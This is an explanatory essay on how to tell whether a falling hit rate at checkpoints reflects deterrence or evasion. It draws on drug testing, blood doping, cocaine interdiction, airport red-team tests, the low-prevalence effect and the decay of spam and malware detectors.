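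Quest Diagnostics has a commercial interest in these numbers, especially in results that make random or hair tests look more revealing than cheaper routine tests. That is a reason to be careful with its headlines, though it has also reported declines, such as in fentanyl positivity in the general workforce, which fell from 0.55% in 2024 to 0.28% in 2025.

### Blood doping in athletics

Positive tests are rarer still in elite sport. Laboratories accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency report a suspicious result in fewer than 2% of tests. Yet researchers who surveyed athletes anonymously at two competitions in 2011 estimated that between 39% and 62% had doped in some way. *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes* (Faiss, Saugy and colleagues, 2020) gives reasons to doubt the survey figures, partly that athletes from 200 countries may have confused doping with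 the misuse of medicines. It also doubts the official figure, because laboratories set their tests to avoid false accusations and so miss many dopers.

Athletes had also adapted. After laboratories learned to detect one widely used drug, many dopers went back to an older method that no test could detect directly. The authorities responded with the athlete biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2009 and athletics in 2011. As *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* explains, the passport tracks an athlete's blood values over time to detect the effects of doping instead of the substance. A statistical model combines population data with the athlete's earlier results to estimate that athlete's normal range. Officials can then aim ordinary tests at athletes with unusual values, so the passport could raise the hit rate of those tests even if the amount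 of doping stayed the same.

Faiss and colleagues used blood samples from all the athletes at the 2011 world championships in Daegu and the 2013 championships in Moscow, 3,683 in total. They combined seven blood values into one score and drew a cumulative curve showing the share of athletes with a score below each value. They compared this curve with two simulated curves, one for a population in which nobody dopes and one in which everybody takes low doses of a blood-boosting drug.

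prevalence = area between the clean curve and the athletes' curve ÷ area between the clean curve and the doped curve

The method can estimate how common doping is without identifying individual dopers. If two curves don't cross, the area between them is the difference between their average scores. If the clean average were 0, the doped average 1 and the athletes' average 0.18, the estimate would be that 18% of the athletes were doping.

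Among endurance athletes, who gain most from blood doping, the estimated share who were doing it fell from 18% in 2011 to 15% in 2013. The fall was not statistically significant, and given the margins of error, the true change could have been anywhere from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about two. The estimate fell from 22% to 12% for women and rose from 15% to 17% for men, but neither change was significant.

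The average also hides large differences between countries. The estimate fell from 74% to 9% in one country and from 89% to 25% in another (the paper names neither). Together these two had only 46 endurance athletes in 2011, but rough arithmetic suggests that they account for the whole overall fall. Without them, the estimate would have risen from about 12% to about 15%, a change small enough to be chance. So the passport, or something else that happened in those two countries, may have had a strong effect there and little effect elsewhere. The fall could also mean that doping was better hidden, since Faiss and colleagues accept that their score may miss some methods of blood doping.

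The raw blood values would have made testing look like a stronger deterrent, because average haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, was 0.3 grams per decilitre lower in Moscow than in Daegu. But the blood score shifted by the same amount in sprinters, jumpers and throwers, who have much less to gain from blood doping. Faiss and colleagues therefore treated the shift as a measurement difference and removed it. A team from Lausanne had run the laboratory in Daegu, while the Moscow laboratory did the work in 2013.

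If 18% of athletes dope and 2% of tests are positive, a test catches about one doper in nine. This is only a rough guide, because the 2% covers all sports and all banned substances. Still, it suggests that the official hit rate is more likely to be low because tests miss dopers than because few athletes dope. It is harder to say whether the passport has deterred many athletes, because two years is a short time, all the athletes knew about the blood tests in advance, and athletics had been testing blood for a decade before the passport began.

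### Cocaine on its way north

Traffickers can respond to checks by moving. The United States and its partners try to intercept cocaine in the "transit zone" between South America and the American market. That zone grew from 2 million to 7 million square miles between 1996 and 2017. The interception effort cost $4.7 billion in fiscal 2016. The US government aimed to seize 40% of the estimated flow by 2015, but Magliocca, McSweeney and colleagues (2019) report in *Modeling cocaine traffickers and counterdrug interdiction forces as a complex adaptive system* that the share had never exceeded 25%.

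Seizures still reached record volumes, and supporters of interdiction cited them as a success. But more cocaine entered the United States in 2015 than in any earlier year. For example, if traffickers ship 1,000 tonnes and patrols seize 25%, patrols stop 250 tonnes and 750 get through. If shipments double and patrols seize 20%, seizures rise to 400 tonnes, but 1,600 tonnes get through.

Magliocca and colleagues built a simulation of Central America to find out whether interdiction itself had caused trafficking to spread. The simulation has three kinds of actor. Local smugglers run fixed transfer points and decide where to send each shipment. Two large trafficking organisations decide which transfer points to use, and open new ones when their losses exceed what they will tolerate. One interdiction force sends patrols each month to the routes where it expects the most success.

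The smugglers estimate risk with the same kind of rule as the drivers in the Rajasthan model:

expected chance of seizure = (2 + seizures on the route) / (2.5 + months observed)

Smugglers start out expecting an 80% chance of seizure on any new route. After ten months, they expect 16% if there were no seizures and 24% if there was one, so a route that nobody patrols gradually comes to look safe. A large seizure has the opposite effect on the interdiction force, which sends more patrols to a route that smugglers are about to leave. The force also gains capacity when it beats its target, so its budget depends on seizures.

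The researchers compared the results with a U.S. government database of estimated cocaine flows from 2000 to 2014. The simulated traffic began on direct routes to Guatemala and Honduras, then moved south as seizures made long trips riskier. The database shows the same shift. The timing also matched well in five places, though not in the Petén region of Guatemala. A version of the model without the two large organisations did much worse, because local smugglers could not see that remote areas had become relatively safe.

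When the researchers gave the interdiction force more capacity, it seized a greater volume of cocaine, but the value of a typical seizure did not change significantly above the lowest capacity level. The number of active transfer points did not fall. Smugglers sent smaller loads and lost more of them early in the journey, where a kilogram is worth less.

Magliocca and colleagues conclude that interdiction is why trafficking is so widespread. Their model makes that plausible but does not prove it. They tuned the model to some of the data they tested it against, including data from three of the five places where it fitted well. Traffickers respond to seizures in both versions of the model, so comparing the versions tests how traffickers coordinate, not whether interdiction makes them move. The database's seizure records also reflect where the police look as well as where the drugs go, as *Towards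 spatially disaggregated cocaine supply chain modeling* points out, so some of the southward shift could be a change in where the police were looking.

Better targeting did not solve the problem in a later version of the model. In *Coupling agent-based simulation and spatial optimization models* (Magliocca, Price and colleagues, 2022), the interdiction force calculated the best places for its patrols. The force seized more cocaine, but the average seizure was worth less and traffickers spread out over more routes.

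Real trafficking has spread further too. By 2017, cocaine shipped across the Atlantic sold for an estimated $24 billion to $34 billion a year, close to the $37 billion American market. *Towards spatially disaggregated cocaine supply chain modeling* describes smugglers hiding cocaine in legal container cargo, of which the United States scans only about 4%. Pressure on the northern routes may have diverted cocaine towards Europe, but European demand was growing anyway. Some production may also be moving to Central America, where a study reported in Ohio State University's *Central America could play troubling new role in cocaine trade* (2024) found 55 operations to destroy coca crops between 2017 and 2022. The crop still seems rare there.

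Interdiction may still have some effect. Its defenders argue that it keeps cocaine more expensive than it would be in a legal market, and prices along the trafficking route give this argument some support. In the figures Magliocca and colleagues use, a kilogram costs $4,500 in Panama and roughly twice that 1,000 kilometres further north. Part of the increase presumably compensates traffickers for risk. But wholesale prices in the United States have fallen considerably since 1980, so traffickers seem to have found ways to keep these costs down.

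### Where the causes can't be separated

None of these programmes reduced violations to zero. The inspection game predicts this, because a screener who gives up when hits become rare never eliminates the last violators. But violations would also persist under any check that misses people, and some people will take drugs whatever the risk, so this result does not show which explanation is right.

With a comparison group, researchers can estimate an effect instead of guessing at it. Civilians were a reasonable comparison for the armed forces, and comparison with sprinters and throwers helped to expose a measurement error in Moscow. The cocaine researchers had no comparable region without interdiction, so they had to use a simulation.

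Even a good comparison group may not separate people who stop using drugs from people who leave the tested group. Telling them apart requires following the same individuals, and of these records only the 1980–84 survey did that. It found that some users stopped and others left. The people who left the military had been its heaviest users of marijuana, with 61.9% reporting use in 1980. By 1984 their rate had fallen, but by less than the rate among those who stayed and faced the tests.

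## How can one tell whether a falling hit rate means success or evasion?

A comparison group can show how much of a fall in the hit rate is due to the checks, but checkpoint operators seldom have one. They can still run their own tests. In the customs hall, where the hit rate has halved from 4.8% to 2.4%, the officers could start by checking some travellers at random.

### Random checks outside the targeting rule

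The officers' usual hit rate depends on both their targeting rule and the travellers. If they also check a random sample of everyone in the hall, the hit rate in that sample (1.6% in the original hall) depends only on the base rate and the detection probability.

If the random rate is still 1.6% after the overall rate has halved, carriers are probably still as common in the hall and the officers still as good at finding them. Either the officers have diluted their checks, or their rule no longer picks out carriers, perhaps because carriers have learned it. The officers can tell which from their records, since dilution requires more checks. If the random rate has fallen too, the sample can't show whether carriers gave up, took another route into the country or hid their goods better, or whether the officers became careless.

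Random checks reduce the number of hits only slightly, but it takes a long time to get an answer from them. If the officers move 100 of their 1,000 checks from the rule to the lottery, they lose about three of their 48 hits, but the lottery yields fewer than two finds. Even 1,000 random checks before the fall and 1,000 after it may not be enough. If the officers make 16 finds and then 8, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If they make 2,000 checks in each period and finds drop from 32 to 16, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time.

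When violations are very rare, a random sample may contain none at all, which doesn't mean that there are none. If a share *p* of all cases are violations and a check always finds them, the chance that *n* random checks find nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A screener who finds nothing in *n* random checks can therefore be 95% confident that the base rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which recommends the rule to surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 operations all went well can rule out only a complication rate above about 10%.

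A screener needs 300,000 random checks without a find to show that violations are rarer than 1 in 100,000. If checks find only half of the violations present, the screener needs 600,000, because the upper bound on the violation rate becomes 3 / (n × detection probability), where n is the number of checks. The detection probability must be estimated separately, since random checks don't measure it.

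Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that people who adopt the bound to be cautious can go wrong when they use it in further calculations. For example, 1,000 random checks at American airports would probably find no guns, which gives a bound of 0.3%. Treating that as an estimate would mean expecting 904 million passengers to bring 2.7 million guns a year, about 400 times as many as TSA finds. Winkler and colleagues advise combining the sample with whatever is already known about the rate.

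### Evidence from outside the checks

Evidence of violations that doesn't come from the checks can separate deterrence from evasion. The night accidents in Rajasthan and the mystery shoppers' purchases in Chile are examples. In the customs hall, the number of carriers who get through falls from 152 to 76 if half of them quit, but rises to 176 if evasion or a worse screener has halved the hit rate. A survey of people who buy the contraband should show a fall in the first case and a rise in the second.

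The fall, a halving, would show up in almost any survey, but the 16% rise could be lost in ordinary variation. So if the survey shows no change, it is unlikely that half the carriers have quit, but the officers can't tell whether evasion has made things worse. They also can't tell displacement, disguise and a worse screener apart, since all three let 176 carriers through.

Evidence that can distinguish success from evasion has to be independent of the screen. A bank's list of confirmed frauds is no help if its staff investigate only the payments its filter flags. The evidence also has to cover the places where violators might go, as the accident figures in Rajasthan did by including roads without checkpoints. Finally, violations have to lead to the measured harm fairly often. A knife carried on a London street may lead to an ambulance call the same night, but very few guns carried onto aircraft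 lead to a hijacking, so a year without hijackings is almost no evidence about how many guns got through.

### Planted test cases

Testers can estimate the detection probability by sending through a known number of violations and counting the share that officers find. The best-known tests of this kind took place at American airports. In 2015, ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures* reported that government "red teams" posing as passengers had got past screeners in 67 of 70 tests. In one, an agent set off an alarm, and the officer who then patted him down still missed a fake explosive. The detection rate was about 4%, but with only 70 tests, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1% to 12%.

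TSA opened a training academy for its officers and changed its procedures. After another round of tests in 2017, an anonymous source told ABC News that the results were better. International Airport Review's *‘Disturbing’ TSA failures laid bare in undercover test* reports that the source put the failure rate at around 80%. The official results are secret, and the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG, 2017) said publicly only that the tests had revealed weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA’s Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) used much the same words about tests of checked luggage.

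Outsiders therefore can't tell how much the screeners improved. A lower failure rate could also mean the second round of tests was easier. The tests can also be faulty. The U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) notes that TSA found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015.

Many airports also use an easier test called threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. At one European airport, screeners found 88% of these, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. This does not conflict with the 4% in the United States, because the red teams were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, while the software tests only how well screeners read X-rays. Some of the added pictures may also look artificial enough for screeners to recognize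 them as tests.

Planted tests measure detection only for the kinds of cases that the testers plant, so a screener needs two sets of tests. One set should stay the same from year to year. If the officers start to miss more of these, they have become worse at detection. The other should copy violators' newest methods. If the officers do as well as ever on the old set but badly on the new one, violators have probably found a better disguise.

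If they do well on both, the fall in the hit rate probably comes from dilution, deterrence or displacement. It could still come from a disguise that the testers don't know about. This is a real danger because testers learn about disguises largely from people who get caught, so they are likely to miss the most effective ones.

### How screeners get worse as targets become rare

If officers find fewer of the unchanged planted cases, the reason may be the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. In the original experiment, described in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

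As a rough illustration, suppose deterrence cuts the share of carriers among the people checked from 10% to 1%, and officers miss more of them, as in the experiment. They then catch 70% of the carriers they check, down from 84%, and the hit rate falls from 8.4% to 0.7%. This is a twelvefold drop, compared with a tenfold drop if officers had kept catching 84%. The extra misses therefore make deterrence look somewhat more successful than it was, but they explain little of the fall. They also can't start a fall, because they occur only after something else has made carriers rare.

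In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested the effect on 125 new TSA officers, using five sets of X-ray images. Weapons were rare in every set but the fourth, on which the officers did better. Some of the improvement lasted into the fifth set, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. In *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021), Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson found that security professionals also fail to detect fake identity cards when these are rare.

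In the most realistic study, *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without it into the normal work of a hospital breast-screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed far fewer. They may also have been more alert because they knew they were in a study.

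The airport covert tests are weaker evidence for the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95% among baggage screeners as a sign that real screeners have the same trouble as laboratory participants. But the red teams were deliberately hiding items from the screeners, so the misses may have had little to do with rarity.

Whether screeners find a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items might also have been harder to see. If rarity is the main reason, though, anyone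 with a new disguise benefits at first from its rarity as well as from the disguise itself.

Searchers may miss rare targets partly because their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most of the misses at low prevalence to drifting thoughts. Feedback mattered again in Wolfe's *How one block of trials influences the next*, in which 803 people judged pictures of skin lesions online. Rarity made them miss more melanomas only if they got feedback.

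### What helps a tired screener

Most remedies for the low-prevalence effect have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists several, such as showing people which parts of the image they haven't looked at yet, splitting the image in two, and making them wait before they answer. A second searcher reduced the effect in one study but not in another. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven changes, and only one made people find more of the rare targets. In that one, the researchers added short bursts of images in which targets were common and told people how they had done, but this also made people raise more false alarms.

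Planted cases can do the same job when they are spread through the day's work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of 250 images. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra images that all contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the original images and raised no more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every extra image contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter but not the other.

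This limits what planted cases can do against people who adapt. Officers who practise on last year's hiding places will get better at searching those places, but may not get better at finding new ones. Varying the planted cases may not fully solve this, because airport threats differ so much that planting all of them often enough could be impractical. Planting cases also isn't always the best use of effort. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planting cases did not beat having a second person read each scan.

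Extra opinions can even make things worse. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, went back to an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them, and the majority verdict of seven students missed more than that. If each person is right with probability *p*, and they err independently, a majority of three is right with probability

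p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than *p* whenever *p* is below one half. A vote among people who usually miss the target therefore makes a miss more likely.

Epping and colleagues also tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images to train AI systems. A fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and told people whether they had labeled those correctly. When the researchers raised the share of these known images that showed cancerous cells from a fifth to a half, people missed fewer cancers in the images that needed labels. AI models trained on the labels improved too, particularly when the researchers also asked people for probabilities and corrected these because they tended to be too low.

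### Sudden changes of place, time or method

People who evade checks adapt to the ones they know about, so if officers change the checks without warning, they may catch people who were evading the old ones, making the hit rate jump. A jump after a change of place or time suggests displacement, meaning that people had been going where or when there were no checks, while a jump after a change in how officers search suggests disguise, meaning that they had been hiding things from the old searches.

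In the displacement example, 100 carriers have moved from the customs hall to a side road. Suppose 900 other people also use the road. If officers check 200 people there at random one morning, they can expect to check 20 carriers and find contraband on 16, a hit rate of 8%. If the carriers have quit instead, the officers will find nothing.

A surprise check can detect evasion only in the places it covers. The last checkpoint in Rajasthan, for example, gave evidence against displacement to the second road but couldn't rule out displacement to the third. Finding no jump in the hit rate is therefore weaker evidence of success than a jump is of evasion.

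But a jump can have other causes. The side road may always have had more carriers than the hall, so officers need an earlier hit rate for that road, or the hit rate for a similar road where nothing changed. A new scanner may also find things that the old one never could. If the officers have kept X-ray images from before the fall, they can run new image-reading software on those as well as on recent images. If it finds as many extra items in the old images as in the recent ones, carriers were already hiding them before the hit rate fell, so a new disguise doesn't explain the fall.

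The test also becomes less informative over time. Carriers who hear about it will choose a different side road, so the officers learn most on the first morning.

### Two detectors on the same cases

Two detectors that work separately on the same cases can show how many violations both missed. The method is called *capture–recapture*, and biologists use it to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish they catch, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

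Suppose a sniffer dog and an X-ray machine both check the same bags. The dog finds 60 violations, the machine finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The machine found 30 of the dog's 60, or half. If it is no better or worse at finding the dog's violations than at finding any others, its 50 finds must be half of the total, so there are 100 violations:

estimated total = finds by first × finds by second ÷ finds in common = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

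Together the two found 80 different violations, so they missed 20.

This can separate causes that look the same to the dog's handler. If the dog's finds drop to 30 because half the carriers have quit, the machine's finds should drop to 25 and the number found by both to 15, so the estimated number of carriers falls to 50. If the dog's finds drop because carriers have learned to mask the smell, the machine still finds 50, with 15 found by both, and the estimate stays at 100. A tired dog would give the same result as a masked smell, so telling those two apart requires planted cases.

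The estimate is too low when the detectors tend to miss the same violations. Suppose there are 150 violations, 50 easy to find and 100 well hidden, and each detector finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hidden ones. Each then finds 60. Both find the same 36, made up of 32 easy ones and 4 hidden ones, so the estimate is again 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100. The officers would think they had missed 16 violations, but they would have missed 66. Hidden violations that no detector could find would not affect the estimate at all.

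Shared blind spots occur in practice, even when the same person looks twice. In one set of trials in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target on both viewings of 12.8% of the images, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. Violators who adapt make this worse, since anyone who knows about both detectors will try to beat both. The estimate is most reliable when the detectors work on different principles and the violators know about only one of them. Even then, it leaves out everyone who avoided the checkpoint, because neither detector had a chance to catch them.

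### Which result points to which cause

The table shows how each test's result would change from before the hit rate fell if only one cause were responsible. "Share missed" is the capture–recapture estimate of the share of violations that both detectors miss. In practice, several causes work at once, and a test may show only the largest.

| Cause of the fall | Random checks at the same post | Outside evidence of violations | Planted cases | Sudden change in the checks | Share missed, from two detectors |
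|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Same hit rate | Same, or slightly fewer | Found as often | No jump | Same |
| Deterrence | Lower hit rate | Fewer | Found as often, or slightly less as targets become rare | No jump | Same |
| Displacement | Lower hit rate, but the same if violators stay at the post and only avoid the targeting rule | Same, or slightly more | Found as often | Jump at the new place or time | Same, since neither detector sees those who left |
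| Disguise | Lower hit rate | Same, or slightly more | Old methods found as often, new ones less | Jump when the search method changes | Higher, unless the disguise beats both |
| Worse screener | Lower hit rate | Same, or slightly more | Old and new methods both found less often | No jump, unless new staff or equipment take over | Higher, unless both got worse |

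## How do spam, fraud and malware filters decay?

A spam filter checks every message, whereas customs officers search only some travellers' bags. To build the filter, engineers give a learning program thousands of old messages, each marked as spam or legitimate, and the program works out a boundary between the two kinds. The filter then classifies each new message by which side of the boundary it falls on. Filters for card fraud and malware (malicious software) work in much the same way.

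A filter's detection probability can fall even if the filter doesn't change, because its boundary stays where old cases put it while new cases change. Dilution can't lower its hit rate, since it checks everything, and it doesn't get tired or bored.

Researchers can measure this more easily than customs can, because they test filters on collections of cases that somebody has already labelled. They call the detection probability *recall*. They also report *precision*, the share of flagged cases that really are violations, and often combine the two in an F1 score:

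F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 files are malware, and a detector has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 80 malicious files and 45 harmless ones. Its precision is 64%, and its F1 is 0.71 out of a possible 1.

### Ordinary drift and adaptation

The cases a filter screens can change for reasons unrelated to the filter. Android updates change the functions that apps can use, for example, and people spend differently at Christmas. After an Android update, engineers can retrain a filter and leave it alone until the next one. But if spammers are responding to the filter, retraining it leads them to change their messages again. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, point out that learning programs designed to handle drift allow cases to change over time, but don't allow the change to depend on the filter.

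A falling score looks the same in both cases. Adaptation is more likely if the change starts soon after the filter comes into use, affects the features the filter relies on, and appears among violators but not innocent people. It is even more likely if the change is a burden to violators and has no purpose except evading the filter. The best evidence would be the old behaviour returning after the filter is switched off, as pollution did when the air monitors in Zou's study closed.

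### The spammer's move and the filter's reply

Early spam filters worked well until spammers began adding innocent words and breaking up suspicious ones with punctuation. When engineers updated the filters to catch these tricks, spammers found others. Dalvi and colleagues give no figures for this history, but spammers probably had no reason to put stray punctuation in an advertisement except to evade filters.

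They modeled the contest as a game between a spammer and a filter. The filter used naive Bayes, then the standard choice for spam. In simplified form, it looks up how much more common each word is in spam than in legitimate mail and multiplies the ratios. If "free" is eight times as common in spam and "winner" five times, a message containing both words scores 40. With a threshold of 10, the filter blocks it. A spammer who adds three words that are each half as common in spam as in legitimate mail brings the score down to 5, and the message gets through. He looks for the cheapest changes that work and gives up if they cost more than the message is worth.

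The filter's designers can anticipate spammers' disguises. They know which disguise would be easiest for each spam message, so they can calculate how likely an innocent-looking message is to be disguised spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both moves on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The simulated spammer could make up to 20 changes to a message. In these results, blocking a legitimate message counts as ten times as bad as missing a spam message.

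| Spam | Filter | Spam missed, out of 481 | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| With added words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| With added words | Anticipates the spammer | 93 | 0 |
| With synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| With synonyms | Anticipates the spammer | 164 | 1 |

They also trained the filters on the linguistics list and tested them on a different collection of email, to imitate ordinary drift. The filters did only slightly worse than filters trained on that second collection. In this experiment, ordinary drift did little harm to filters that an opponent could ruin.

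But the spammer was a program that had complete information about the filter and didn't account for the filter predicting its moves. When the researchers repeated the game for many rounds, the two sides never settled into stable strategies, unlike the players in the inspection game. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the program dropped them, and then they became useful again. If real spammers behave like this, old tricks should come back once filters no longer detect them.

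### Why shuffled tests flatter malware detectors

By the late 2010s, researchers were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99 for Android malware detectors. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues argued in *TESSERACT* (2018) that faulty tests had inflated such scores, including some in their own earlier work.

Researchers usually test a malware detector by shuffling a collection of apps, training the detector on most of them and testing it on the rest. Malware comes in families of close variants, so shuffling puts some members of a family in the training set and others in the test set. The detector has then already seen near-copies of the malware it has to find, whereas a detector trained in 2014 would have seen no members of a family that first appeared in 2016. The shuffled test therefore shows how well a detector would work if malware stopped changing. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity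 in Enterprise Environments* (2026) treats time-ordered tests as a requirement for any claim about future performance.

Pendlebury and colleagues require every training app to be older than every test app. The malware and the harmless apps must also come from the same period, because otherwise a detector can score well just by telling old apps from new ones. Finally, the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. If 900 of the 1,000 files in the earlier example were malicious, the same detector would flag 720 of them and only 5 harmless files, and its F1 would rise from 0.71 to 0.89. The published score of 0.99 came from a collection that was 86% malware, while estimates of the real share on Android range from about 6% to 19%.

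The researchers collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, a tenth of them malware. They trained detectors on the 2014 apps and tested them on each month of the next two years. To sum up the decay in one number, they defined the *area under time*, or AUT:

AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × the sum, from k = 1 to N − 1, of [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2

Here *f(k)* is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. The formula averages the scores for each pair of neighbouring months, then averages the results. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 in four months has pair averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so its AUT is 0.63.

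DREBIN, a well-known detector, had an F1 of 0.91 in the shuffled test but an AUT of only 0.58 over the two years. MaMaDroid, which had the published score of 0.99, had an F1 of 0.83 and an AUT of 0.32. The shuffled test also hid differences between detectors. A deep-learning detector did about as well as DREBIN in that test but better over the two years, with an AUT of 0.64.

One weakness of AUT is that it gives a month with 100 files the same weight as a month with 10,000. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) weights each period by its number of files instead. If a detector scores 0.9 on 10,000 files one month and 0.3 on 100 files the next, its AUT is 0.6 but its weighted average is 0.89. Weighting by files may change the Android results slightly, since scores dropped in the last three months of 2016, when there were fewer apps.

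### Longer records and newer detectors

Two newer collections of Android apps cover more years, from 2013 to 2025. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) includes more than a million apps. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses about 859,000 and also records what each app did when it ran and how its code was organised. Ponte and colleagues tested 30 detectors of Windows malware. The table gives F1 scores for detectors that were not retrained. The Android detectors use the same learning method and similar features. The Windows rows show the best detector and a well-known one, MalConv.

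| Benchmark | Trained on | At the start | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | Android apps, 2013–14 | 0.97 | 0.59 in 2016–17, 0.47 in 2018–25 |
| Kamol and colleagues | Android apps, 2013 | 0.92 | 0.40 in 2016–17, 0.36 in 2018–25 |
| Ponte and colleagues, best detector | Windows programs up to 2017 | 0.99 | 0.78 in 2019–22 |
| Ponte and colleagues, MalConv | Windows programs up to 2017 | 0.99 | 0.52 in 2019–22 |

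The two Android collections come from the same archive and overlapping teams, so they are not fully independent. In Haque and colleagues' data, scores partly recovered in 2019–2022 before dropping again.

The detectors failed mostly by missing malware. In the same data, the miss rate rose from under 2% to 51% in 2016–17 and to 64% in later years, while the false alarm rate fell from 2.7% to 1.3%. A company that judged its detector by complaints about false alarms would have thought it was improving.

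People who wrote malware in 2016 can't have caused this decay by adapting to the detectors in the Android studies, because researchers trained those detectors years later on old apps. They may have been adapting to the antivirus products of the time, which could have relied on similar signs. Haque and colleagues mention SoumniBot, an Android trojan that scrambles the file describing an app's components so that analysts and detectors have trouble reading it.

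There is also good evidence of ordinary drift. Kamol and colleagues found that the features of harmless apps had changed more since 2013 than those of malware. Developers of harmless apps have little reason to hide from a malware detector, so new Android functions and programming habits are a more likely cause. Haque and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that false positives stayed low because harmless apps behaved more consistently. Both results make sense if the detectors mainly look for signs of old malware, since harmless apps can change a great deal without acquiring those signs.

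Retraining often slows the decay without stopping it. Kamol and colleagues updated a detector every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and its score still fell from 0.96 to 0.71. In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), accuracy with regular retraining stayed around 98% for four malware families but fell to 60% for another in the middle of the year. The paper also found that none of its simple measures of drift reliably predicted the next drop in accuracy across families.

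Ponte and colleagues tested ageing and deliberate attack separately. Their simulated attackers altered malware without breaking it, saw only the detector's answers, and could try up to 500 times per file. These attackers are more realistic than the all-knowing spammer modelled in 2004. On a scale from 0 to 1, one detector scored 0.70 for performance over time, the second-best result, but only 0.06 for resistance to attack. Another scored 0.67 over time and 0.79 for resistance. So a detector that has aged well on old data may still be easy to beat. One detector came first on both measures.

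*EMBER2024* (2025) is a collection of more than 3.2 million files. It includes 6,315 malicious files that at first got past every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many such products. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector released with the collection finds 94% of malware in the ordinary test set, at a false positive rate of 1%, but does much worse on those 6,315 files. Some of them may have been new rather than deliberately disguised.

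Detectors built from AI agents may decay more slowly. *Moirae* (2026) reports that its agents kept an accuracy of 87% to 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector fell from 92% to 62%. Moirae's agents still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. *MARD* (2026), another agent system, reports F1 scores above 84% over five years. Both sets of results come from the systems' own developers. If the agents run on language models trained after 2021, the training data may have included descriptions of the malware used in the test, which would break the rule that training data must be older than test data.

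### Fraud filters that learn from their own catches

The labels in these tests are also imperfect. The Android studies count an app as harmless if no antivirus product on VirusTotal flags it, and as malware if at least four do. Malware that no product detects is counted as harmless. The verdicts also take about a year to settle, which is why Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset at 2016.

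Late and missing labels do more damage when a filter is retrained on its own results, as a bank's fraud filter may be. Suppose the bank's staff investigate only the payments the filter flags, and learn of other frauds only when cardholders complain weeks later. If the bank retrains the filter before the complaints arrive, each undetected fraud goes into the training data as a legitimate payment.

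For example, thieves make 1,000 fraudulent payments a month at a hypothetical bank. In the first month, 800 are large and 200 are small. The filter catches 90% of the large ones but only 10% of the small ones, which look like 1,800 legitimate payments. Of these 2,000 small payments, 10% are fraudulent, but the bank has confirmed only 20 frauds among them, or 1%. The retrained filter flags small payments only if their recorded fraud rate is above 5%, so it stops flagging them.

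Fraudsters notice that small payments get through and make more of them. *Adversarial classification* (2018) suggests that they might replace one huge transaction with several smaller ones.

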